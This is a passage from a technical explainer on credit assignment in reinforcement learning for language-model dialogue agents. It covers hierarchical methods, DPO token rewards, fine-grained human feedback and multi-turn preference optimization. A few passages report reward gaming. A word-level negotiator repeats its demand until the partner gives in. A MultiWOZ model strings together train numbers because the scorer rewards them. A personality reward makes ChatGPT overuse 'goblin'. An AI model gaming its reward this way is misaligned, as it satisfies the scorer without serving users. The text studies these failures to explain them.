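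In the bed example, the upper level could choose between "find out what the customer needs" and "show some beds", leaving the wording to the language model. A critic can easily score these two options, but not every possible reply. Under the current policy, finding out what the customer needs has a value of 0.8 and showing beds has a value of 0.4, so an upper level that always picks the first option raises the sales rate from 60 to 80 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent requires improving the lower level, which still asks about colour half the time.

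### Options

In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed the options framework, the general theory of decisions that last several steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) describes an *option* as a policy over actions that runs until it terminates. A second policy, the manager, then selects the next option. For example, "find out what the customer needs" could be an option that lasts for several questions and ends once the assistant knows the size, colour and budget.

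The manager treats the whole option as one decision. If the option lasts k turns, the bootstrapped target for its value is

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the option ends. In a dialogue of 20 replies, options of four turns each leave the manager with only five decisions. The discount still depends on how many turns have passed, so with γ at 0.95 the value after a four-turn option has a weight of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A manager therefore can't escape the discount by choosing longer options.

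Writing a single reply also fits the definition of an option, since its actions are tokens and it ends when the reply does. An ordinary language model has only this one option, so a manager would have nothing to choose between. A hierarchy needs several options, which a person or an algorithm has to supply.

### A numerical code for each reply

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, had the model invent its own set. Their method, LaRL, has an encoder that reads the conversation and picks a code z, and a decoder that turns the code into words:

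p(z, reply | conversation) = p(z | conversation) × p(reply | z)

The discrete codes have ten parts, each with 20 possible values. The encoder therefore outputs only 200 probabilities, but they cover 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, codes. Without labels for the codes, the model first learns from human dialogues to pick codes from which the decoder can reproduce the human replies. REINFORCE then updates only the encoder, making codes more likely when high returns follow them, so the decoder's wording for any given code stays the same.

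The experiments used small recurrent networks, an older design than that of current language models. One task was a negotiation over items such as hats and balls. The other used MultiWOZ, the collection of service dialogues on which Jang and colleagues later tested GPT-Critic. The comparison method applied REINFORCE to every word. In the results below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human replies, and BLEU measures how much its wording overlaps with those replies.

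| Result after reinforcement learning | Word-level | LaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation: average reward | 7.61 | 7.27 |
| Negotiation: number of different replies used | 5 | 202 |
| Negotiation: perplexity (lower is better) | 8.23 | 6.14 |
| MultiWOZ: dialogues with all requests answered | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| MultiWOZ: perplexity (lower is better) | 17.11 | 5.22 |
| MultiWOZ: BLEU (higher is better) | 1.4 | 12.8 |

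LaRL earned almost no more task reward than word-level training, but its language stayed readable. The word-level negotiator repeated its demand for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner accepted, and it used only five different replies across all the test scenarios. On MultiWOZ, the word-level model strung together train numbers and days because the scoring program rewarded them.

It is less clear that the codes themselves caused LaRL's gains, because freezing the decoder would probably protect the wording anyway. Zhao and colleagues protected the word-level method differently, by having it occasionally imitate human replies, which improved its language on MultiWOZ but limited its reward. They did not compare LaRL with a word-level method that had RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The user's turns in MultiWOZ are also fixed, so only the negotiation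 task tested whether the codes help with planning.

### How codes lose their meaning

Such a model is usually trained with an additional network that picks the code after reading the human reply, and the decoder learns to interpret those codes. In a live conversation the reply doesn't exist yet, so the encoder has to pick a code from the conversation alone, and the decoder may receive one it never learned to interpret. Before any reinforcement learning, the discrete-code model trained this way had a perplexity of about 80 in the negotiation. When the encoder picked the codes during training as well, perplexity was 5.35.

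The encoder also has to try varied codes for reinforcement learning to find better ones. A small penalty that pushed the code probabilities closer to equal raised the best negotiation reward from 4.23 to 7.27. Without the penalty, the probabilities were too concentrated after imitation learning, so the encoder explored little.

Zhao and colleagues also tried continuous codes, which are vectors of unrestricted numbers. These performed worse than discrete codes, and reinforcement learning on them often diverged. The researchers suspect that training moved the codes into regions the decoder had not been trained on, where its output is unpredictable. Each part of a discrete code always has one of 20 known values, although the combination can still be unfamiliar.

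An earlier method tied codes more directly to what a message achieves. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2018) trained its representation of a message to predict the sentences and actions that followed. "Which size?" and "What size would you like?" should then get similar codes, because customers answer them in similar ways.

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) applies latent codes to newer models and reports an average gain of 4 per cent over token-level reinforcement learning for agents that converse about images. The gains were small for fluency, where both approaches were strong, and larger for qualities such as a consistent tone.

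### Training the words along with the code

Saleh and colleagues trained both levels in a method called VHRL. For each reply, the manager samples a vector z from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the conversation. The worker, which writes the words, reads both z and a summary of the conversation. The loss for one reply is

L = −[αRᵐ log p(z | s) + βRʷ log π(reply | z, s)]

where Rᵐ and Rʷ are the observed future returns for the manager and the worker, and α and β set how much each level's term counts. The formula allows different rewards for each level, but the experiments used the same ones for both. VHRL has no critic, and like LaRL it began with a recurrent network trained on human conversations, in this case 109,000 from Reddit.

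During reinforcement learning, the model talked to a fixed copy of itself for seven utterances. It was rewarded for positive sentiment, asking questions and staying close in meaning to what the other speaker said, and penalized for toxicity and repeating itself. When trained on one reward at a time, VHRL and word-level REINFORCE improved sentiment and reduced toxicity equally well, but VHRL was better at avoiding repetition and staying close in meaning. Saleh and colleagues suggest that sentiment and toxicity depend mostly on word choice, while repetition depends on what the whole sentence adds to the conversation.

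Word-level training scored higher on asking questions because the model learned to ask the same question repeatedly. People who chatted with the two models rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to what they had said. The four ratings added up to 9.80 for the word-level model and 14.14 for VHRL.

The researchers then trained models on all five rewards together and again had people rate them.

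| Training after imitation | Sum of four ratings |
|---|---|
| VHRL | 14.49 |
| None | 14.27 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 13.84 |
| Manager and worker trained separately | 12.24 |

The difference between VHRL and no reinforcement learning is only 0.22 points, and the results have no margin of error. However, VHRL improved the measures it was trained on without making the conversations worse for people, which word-level training failed to do.

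The last row shows that training two levels can be hard. This version alternated between updating the manager and updating the worker, and the worker's gradients no longer reached the manager. Its ratings were lower than before reinforcement learning began. One possible reason is that each level was adapting to an outdated version of the other. If the code for a question about size gradually starts to produce questions about delivery, the manager's preference for that code no longer makes sense. Saleh and colleagues give another reason, that a manager choosing among high-dimensional vectors needs the worker's gradients to learn well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. LaRL avoids the first problem by freezing the decoder, but this also prevents its wording from improving.

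### Subgoals that last several turns

Codes in LaRL and VHRL last for one reply. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, use subgoals that can last much longer. At each turn, their agent writes three fields:

- a decision to KEEP the current subgoal or SWITCH to a new one
- the subgoal, copied from the previous turn or newly written
- the command for the environment

To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the agent might set itself the subgoal of finding the cup, then cleaning it, then storing it. An agent without explicit subgoals might go to the cabinet without the cup. A single language model writes all three fields, so HiPER needs no separate manager. Because subgoals are free text, nobody has to list them in advance.

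All three decisions learn from the reward that the environment gives for the task. Writing G for the return from the current turn onwards, their advantages are

A_switch = E[G | s, old subgoal, decision] − E[G | s, old subgoal]

A_subgoal = E[G | s, SWITCH, new subgoal] − E[G | s, SWITCH]

A_command = E[G | s, subgoal, command] − E[G | s, subgoal]

The subgoal term applies only when the agent switches. Suppose the shopping assistant first chooses the subgoal "find out what the customer needs" and then asks "Which size?". The subgoal has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the question has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1. After the customer answers "Double", suppose the assistant keeps the subgoal a third of the time and otherwise switches. Keeping has a value of 0.8, and switching has an average value of 0.95. The value before this decision is therefore 0.9, so KEEP has an advantage of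 −0.1 and SWITCH has an advantage of +0.05.

The +0.2 and +0.1 are the same advantages that "Which" and "size" had at the token level. Within one turn, HiPER's formula divides the credit for a reply as token-level credit does, but into two or three large pieces. A subgoal also influences later turns, which is the larger difference. HiPER credits a subgoal with the combined result of all the turns it covers, and each command with its improvement over the expected result under that subgoal. Peng and colleagues prove that the average update is correct apart from errors in the critic, and that its variance is lower than with ordinary GAE.

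With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HiPER completed 97.4 per cent of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 83.3 per cent of the shopping tasks in WebShop. GiGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, was 6.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 8.3 behind on WebShop. VETTA, the later method by Chen and colleagues, has no upper-level policy. With the same base model, it came within two points of HiPER on ALFWorld but was more than seven behind on WebShop. These scores don't isolate the effect of HiPER's credit assignment, because different teams produced them and HiPER also changes the prompt.

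Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, observe that a trained agent with the option to keep its subgoal may still replace it almost every turn, or may keep one that no longer fits. In the first case, the upper level has to choose a subgoal for nearly every reply, so the hierarchy does little to shorten the chain of decisions. In the second, the shopping assistant might keep asking questions after the customer has asked to pay.

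STAC adds costs for switching subgoals too early and for keeping one too long, and trains the switching policy to keep both costs within limits. The table shows its gains in percentage points over a strong hierarchical baseline.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.1 | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +23.5 | +15.8 |

These gains suggest that the timing of switches matters a lot, at least for very small models. A larger model might time them better without extra costs.

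In *StraTA*, the agent writes a short strategy at the start of a task, keeps it throughout, and bases all its later actions on it. Training covers both the strategy and the actions. Fixing the strategy removes the risk of constant replanning, but it also means the strategy can't take account of anything the agent learns later. This is a serious limitation for a shopping assistant that doesn't know at the start what size of bed the customer wants.

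### A written strategy for each reply

Conversational agents can also write a new strategy before every reply. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) does this for social tasks, using one stage to write the strategy and another to write the reply. Its training method, LHRL-VGR, applies reinforcement learning to both stages with an utterance-level, goal-based reward.

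Training both stages worked significantly better than training either one alone. Reinforcement learning was particularly effective on the strategy stage, while improving only the replies helped little overall when the strategies were mediocre. Human experts also preferred the trained model's strategies and replies to those of the baselines. Some of the benefit came from the two-stage format itself, since a model that only imitated examples in this format, without reinforcement learning, beat every baseline except those that combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

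The two stages can also be separate agents. In *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026), an "Expert Agent" plans the strategy and a "Customer Service Agent" writes the reply. A joint reward model ties their training to business results at the end of the conversation.

A written strategy lacks the small action set that made codes attractive, since there are about as many possible 20-word strategies as 20-word replies. The upper level has to rely on the language model's earlier training to produce sensible strategies. But because the strategy is in ordinary language, the lower level doesn't have to learn what a code means, and developers can read the strategy when a conversation goes wrong.

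The strategy they read may have little to do with the reply, though. The customer never sees the strategy, so it can affect the reward only through what the lower level writes. If the lower level's output doesn't depend on the strategy, every strategy for that reply has the same value and an advantage of zero. The upper level then learns nothing useful, and noisy estimates can still push it in random directions. LaRL prevents this by giving its decoder only the code, so the code must contain all the information needed to write the reply. In VHRL and HiPER, the lower level also receives the conversation or the current state, so it could write a reasonable reply without using the plan.

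A developer can check whether the strategy guides the words by swapping in a different strategy. If the assistant still asks "Which size?" after its strategy changes from "find out what the customer needs" to "show some beds", the strategy isn't guiding the words. The LHRL-VGR results suggest that the system's replies follow its strategies, because training the strategy stage alone would otherwise have had little effect.

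## What a preference between two replies teaches about their tokens

When the shopping assistant sells a bed, a program can record a reward of 1. Most requests have no such outcome, so RLHF relies on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. These choices are between complete replies, so it is unclear how much they can teach a model about any single word.

### What a comparison fixes

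Developers usually describe these choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each reply y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Suppose the immediate list of beds has a reward of 0, "Which colour?" has 1 and "Which size?" has 2. People then prefer the question about size to the one about colour in 73 per cent of comparisons, and to the list in 88 per cent. A reward model learns by minimizing −log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply)) over many such pairs.

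Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would give the same percentages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward model's scores for replies to different prompts are therefore hard to compare, and *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that comparisons only make sense between items linked by similar comparisons in the training data.

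Real choices also violate the model's assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Groups of people may also want different things, and pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which groups exist.

### Different token rewards with the same total

Rafailov and colleagues connect these choices to tokens by writing a reply's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Many sets of token rewards then fit the same choices. Two such sets for the bed example follow, again with one token per word and "Here" standing for the whole list.

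| Token | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 0 | 0 |
| "Which" | +3 | 0 |
| "size" after "Which" | −1 | +2 |
| "colour" after "Which" | −2 | +1 |

Both sets give the three replies totals of 0, 2 and 1, so whole-reply comparisons cannot distinguish the sets, however many are collected. Yet "size" looks like a mistake in the first set and receives all the reward in the second.

The general rule is that two sets of rewards are equivalent if

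r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the text so far. Here Φ is 3 after "Which" and 0 at the start and end of a reply. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a change leaves the best policy the same. An accurate critic that counts reward to the end of the reply also removes the difference. With the assistant's current habits, "Which" has an advantage of +0.75 and "size" has +0.5 under both sets. But a program that credited each token with only its own reward would discourage "size" under the first set and encourage it under the second.

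More comparisons can settle a different uncertainty, about which feature of a reply people prefer. If people have only compared "Which size?" with the list, their choices don't show whether they like being asked a question or like the mention of size. A reward model that credits "Which" would also give "Which colour?" a high score, while one that credits "size" would not. Comparing "Which colour?" with the other replies would show which they like. But people can't compare every possible reply, so a reward model has to score most replies by generalizing from similar text.

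### The case for one action per reply

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that single-turn RLHF should treat the whole reply as one action. The reward model scores only finished replies, and appending a token has a deterministic result, so training can ignore the intermediate states between the prompt and the complete reply. They also think a token-level critic would have little variance to remove, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Bootstrapping from a critic would therefore add bias without usefully reducing variance.

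Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), needs no critic. It samples several replies to each prompt and credits each reply with its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four replies have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their credits are about +1.67, +0.33, −1 and −1.

Models with about 7 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared their summaries with reference summaries, and their replies with the ones people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

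| Method | Credit | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies per prompt | Reply | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | Reply | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The second and third rows are the best test of the action unit. The learned baseline estimates a value for each partial reply, much like ArCHer's optional one, while REINFORCE subtracts a running average of past rewards from every reply's score. The simpler baseline did no worse, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' view, although a learned baseline greatly helped ArCHer in Guess My City.

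PPO's much lower scores are weaker evidence about tokens because PPO also clips its updates and can bootstrap. In a separate test, the reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0. The Llama-based PPO model's dialogue replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run may have gone badly. Ahmadian and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where only complete replies receive a reward, and they did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

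### Token values inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards good replies and penalizes moving away from a reference model π_ref. The policy that does best on this objective is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r gives β log[π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison, which leaves the DPO loss:

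L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. This derivation treats each reply as one action. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same loss from tokens:

1. The best policy chooses token a with probability exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/β). Q\* and V\* include the penalty for moving away from the reference model.
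2. Within a reply, Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V\*(s′), and V\* is 0 once the reply has ended.
3. Combining the two gives β log[π\*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).
4. When these terms are summed over a reply, every V\* cancels except the one for the prompt. Both replies share that prompt, so it drops out of the comparison too.

Step 3 has the same form as the rule for equivalent rewards, with V\* as Φ. DPO therefore selects one set of token rewards from all those that fit, and each reward is the token's advantage under the best policy. In the bed example with β = 1, the set is −1.11 for "Here", +0.51 for "Which", +0.38 for "size" and −0.62 for "colour". The totals still differ by 1 from one reply to the next.

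The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both replies start from the same prompt and run to their end, and that training finds the best policy. The last assumption matters most. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that *every* language model is optimal for some set of token rewards, so anyone can calculate such rewards from a badly trained model too. They acknowledge that whether these rewards match what people value depends on the training data. If the data left it unclear whether people liked the question or the mention of size, DPO's token rewards would be unclear too.

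The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then took a correct summary about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and turned the entry-level position into a management one. The token rewards changed at both errors and stayed much the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one hand-made example with obvious mistakes.

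Beam search keeps several partial replies and extends the most probable ones. In a test on 256 prompts, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams the summaries became far too long and the win rate fell, so the model's learned preferences were reliable only within limits.

DPO does not necessarily make a preferred reply more probable. Its loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, one for each reply, that compare the reply's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. The gap can grow while both log-ratios fall. Rafailov and colleagues observed this when they had first trained the reference model to imitate the preferred replies. Any move away from the reference model must, on average, lower the log-probability of the replies that the reference model generates.

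Later checks of DPO's token rewards gave mixed results. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined one pair of replies and found nearly uniform rewards across tokens, although DPO did give lower rewards to some errors, such as a wrong "13". This is weak evidence because it rests on a single pair and the paper promotes a rival method. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the tokens with the largest implicit rewards during training. The overall ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top 20 per cent of tokens at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the final top 20 per cent. A method that uses these rewards to select important tokens could therefore select different ones at different points in training.

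*TokenRatio* (2026) gets a token-level signal by assuming that, at each position, the preferred reply's next token is better than the rejected reply's, given the text before each token. This gives every token a label that the person who compared the replies never provided. If the preferred reply misspells "colour", the misspelling counts as better than whatever the other reply has at that position.

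### Asking people about parts of a reply

People can supply the missing information by marking the parts they object to. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, train with rewards at the end of each sentence or part of a sentence. Their experiment on toxic text shows what placement alone can do. An existing classifier T scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1, and each new sentence earns

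T(text before the sentence) − T(text including the sentence)

These rewards add up over a reply to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text. The comparison method gave a reward of 1 − T(whole text) at the end. Without discounting, both versions therefore favour the same replies and differ only in when the reward arrives.

GPT-2 started with a toxicity score of 0.192. Training with the single final reward lowered it to 0.130, and training with sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081. The score is the worst of four attempts per prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer steps and kept the text more fluent. Since the total reward was the same under both methods, the way it was divided clearly affected learning.

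In a second experiment, workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false sentences and missing information in answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. For comparison, the same workers also chose between whole answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

| Training | Phrases judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
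|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Whole-reply preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

Training on preferences between whole replies made the answers more factual but less relevant. Training on marked errors made them more factual still, without the loss of relevance. The scores favour the model trained on marked errors, because they come from the reward models used to train it, but people who marked errors in the answers ranked the models in the same order. When asked about overall quality, people preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5 per cent of 200 cases and the model trained on whole-reply preferences in 24.5 per cent, a gap of only 12 answers.

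Separate rewards also let a developer choose which errors matter most, which a single preference score does not. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of factual sentences from 76 to 86 per cent and the average length from 75 to 110. However, this experiment changed both the location of the feedback and the kinds of error it described, so it can't show how much location contributed. The whole-reply reward model was also poor, matching people's choices only 57.2 per cent of the time. The completeness model, which also compared whole answers but scored only one quality, matched them 70.9 per cent of the time.

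Theory suggests that the form of the feedback matters as well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), a learner receives feedback on each of m equal segments. If the feedback is a yes or no, the bounds on how much reward it loses while learning depend on

exp(H r_max / 2m)

where H is the number of steps and r_max the largest reward per step. With H r_max at 10, this factor is about 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. If the feedback is instead the exact sum of rewards in each segment, more segments barely help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of problems. Both results concern much simpler learners than language models, but they give a reason to ask people for several yes-or-no judgements on a long reply.

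### Learning phrase rewards from whole-reply labels

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, try to learn rewards for short phrases without collecting new human judgments. Their program starts a new segment wherever the language model is highly uncertain about the next token, since the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. A reward model scores each segment and is trained to give a higher average score to the whole reply that people preferred.

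Those choices can't determine the individual scores, for the same reason they couldn't separate the two sets of rewards for "Which size?". The method relies on the reward model generalizing from phrases in many different replies. Yin and colleagues argue that this is easier for phrases than for tokens, which may be meaningless fragments of words. In one answer about earthquakes, their model consistently gave low rewards to repeated sentences.

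They trained reward models and then language models with each unit. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by another language model.

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 27.1 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Token | 27.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 26.2 | 25.1 |

Segment-level rewards did best with all three models. Sentence-level rewards, tested only with Phi-3-mini, scored 25.6, so smaller units did not always help. When the team used the segment reward model to score each Phi-3-mini reply only at the end, the win rate was 27.2, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The gain therefore seems to come from giving rewards during the reply, as in the experiment on toxic text.

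The method's results depend heavily on how the rewards are scaled, though. Yin and colleagues rescale each segment's reward according to its position in the reply. With three simpler treatments of the rewards, segment training scored between 17.3 and 20.3, well below training on whole replies. Rescaling thus made a larger difference than the choice of unit. The two training stages are also mismatched, because the reward model learns from the average over segments while PPO maximizes their sum. Adding a segment as good as the rest leaves the average unchanged but can raise the sum.

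### Words that accompany a good reply

Suppose the shopping assistant sometimes begins with "Certainly!", and this has no effect on what it writes next or on sales. Whole-reply credit still gives the word +0.3 when "Which size?" follows, +0.1 when "Which colour?" follows and −0.2 when a list follows. These credits average zero when weighted by how often the assistant gives each reply, but a single credit typically differs from zero by about 0.21. The average typically differs from zero by about 0.02 after 100 replies and 0.002 after 10,000.

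An accurate token-level critic gives "Certainly!" a credit of 0 from the first reply. But if the critic overrates conversations where the reply begins with that word, more samples don't help until the critic improves.

Averaging also requires fresh replies. In a fixed set of comparisons, a careful employee who also asks good questions may have written most of the replies containing "Certainly!" DPO could then train the model to favour the word, and repeating the same comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

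*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) tries to assign each reward to the tokens it concerns when several programs check a reply. In its example, a model writes a database query in the right format, but the query fails. A shared advantage spreads the penalty over the whole reply, where credit for the format can outweigh it. The method has the model reread its reply twice, first with information from all the checkers and then without one checker's information. Tokens whose probabilities change most between the two readings get more of that checker's credit or penalty. In the example, the penalties fell mainly on the column name "telefone" and the selected columns, while credit for the format went to the formatting tags.

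Finer credit assignment does not help when the reward is biased toward a word. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) links the overuse of words such as "delve" to learning from human feedback. In an experiment that imitated the feedback process, participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words.

OpenAI had a similar problem with "goblin", which ChatGPT used 175 per cent more often after the release of GPT-5.1. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without either word. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7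 per cent of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

More samples would only have confirmed that "goblin" earned a higher score, and an accurate token-level critic would have credited the word sooner. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

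## What preferences can shape when value runs across turns

The comparisons in the last section were all between single replies. A judge who sees only the first reply may well prefer the list of beds, but one who reads two complete conversations will more often prefer a conversation that began with a question, because more of those conversations end in a suitable purchase.

### Two judges of the same request

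Suppose the judge of first replies prefers the list to either question in 80 per cent of comparisons and has no preference between the questions. The judge of conversations picks the one with a suitable purchase, or chooses at random if both or neither has one. A conversation that opens with "Which size?" then beats one that opens with a list in 75 per cent of comparisons (0.5 + (0.9 − 0.4)/2).

Let a reply's value be its chance of winning against a sample from the current model. The average value is then 0.5, and the advantages are as follows.

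| First reply | Judge of first replies | Judge of whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Lists beds at once | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| "Which size?" | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| "Which colour?" | −0.15 | +0.05 |

These effects have the same direction whether the action is a token or an utterance. With the first judge, utterance-level credit gives each word of "Which size?" −0.15, while token-level credit gives −0.15 to "Which" and 0 to "size", so questions become rarer in both cases. With the second judge, utterance-level credit gives each word +0.15, while token-level credit gives +0.10 to "Which" and +0.05 to "size", so questions become more common.

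If the training program used the second judge's verdict only to adjust the last reply of each conversation, the assistant might get better at recommending beds but would learn nothing about asking questions. The program therefore has to credit the question with the value of the recommendation it led to, unless the judge of the first reply can foresee the rest of the conversation.

### Comparing whole conversations

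People who rate single turns have particular trouble judging clarifying questions. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that these raters cannot tell whether asking is better than answering until they see how the user responds and what the model does with the response.

Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), therefore compares finished conversations. The current model generates two conversations from the same starting prompt, and a preference model trained on earlier comparisons estimates the probability that one is better than the other. The action value of a reply is the probability that the conversation it leads to will be preferred, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Without the penalty, this is the value used for the right-hand column of the table. Because the other conversation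 also starts from the original prompt, a reply is compared with conversations that may have diverged at earlier turns.

A critic predicts one value per turn, GAE carries the advantages back across turns, and the update applies each advantage to a whole reply. MTPO does not assume that every conversation has a fixed reward, so it can learn from circular preferences. Shani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where each state has its own table entry, MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included.

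They tested MTPO with a simulated teacher and student, both played by small T5 language models. The student has a preferred way of learning, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. The researchers compared MTPO with multi-turn RLHF, which learns a reward for whole conversations, and with two single-turn versions of RLHF. In one, the judge compared two replies by their likely effect on the conversation. In the other, the program continued both conversations to the end and the judge compared the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each multi-turn method won.

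| Method | Against single-turn RLHF, judge sees the replies | Against single-turn RLHF, judge sees the continuations | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 60.1 | 59.2 | – |
| MTPO | 60.8 | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| MTPO, mixed with the reference model | 64.6 | 63.4 | 58.8 |

Showing the judge how the conversations continued did not help single-turn RLHF. The version with continuations won 48.5 per cent of comparisons against the version without them. Shani and colleagues point out that value estimates based on these continuations become biased once the policy changes, just as returns from old conversations do.

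In LMRL-Gym's car-dealer task, MTPO learned from comparisons alone and scored an average of 58.6 on price. A method that used the actual prices scored 58.4, and multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2. All of these experiments used language models in place of people, and the goal in the teaching task was to match the preferences of Google's Gemini Ultra. The results therefore show that conversation-level comparisons can train a model, but not how consistently people would make them.

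### Two futures from the same point

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, do without a critic. Their method, REFUEL, repeats four steps:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The model writes two different replies at that turn, and the program continues both conversations to the end.
3. An existing reward model scores each complete conversation.
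4. The program trains the model to make the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the difference in score.

If y and y′ are the two replies and R and R′ the scores of their conversations, the loss is

L = ( (1/η) × [log(π(y | s)/π_old(y | s)) − log(π(y′ | s)/π_old(y′ | s))] − (R − R′) )²

where η sets the size of the step. A single difference R − R′ is noisy, but over many pairs it averages to Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′), because the current model completed both conversations. As in DPO, the term that depends only on the shared history cancels.

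In the bed example, the probability of a sale is 0.5 higher after "Which size?" than after the list. With η = 1 and a perfect fit, one round multiplies the odds of asking that question rather than giving the list by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. The assistant then lists beds in 40 per cent of conversations, asks about size in 33 per cent and colour in 27 per cent. The loss contains only the two replies at the chosen turn and treats each as a unit. Later replies are used only to measure the value of those two.

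Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulating the user. They compared their method with REBEL, which uses the same regression on whole replies but was designed for single turns. Because both methods treat a whole reply as the action, the experiment is a good test of the effect of the horizon. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one.

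| Replies trained | Source of the earlier turns | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only (REBEL) | Stored conversations | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Any turn (REBEL) | Stored conversations | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Last only (REBEL) | Current model | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn (REFUEL) | Current model | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

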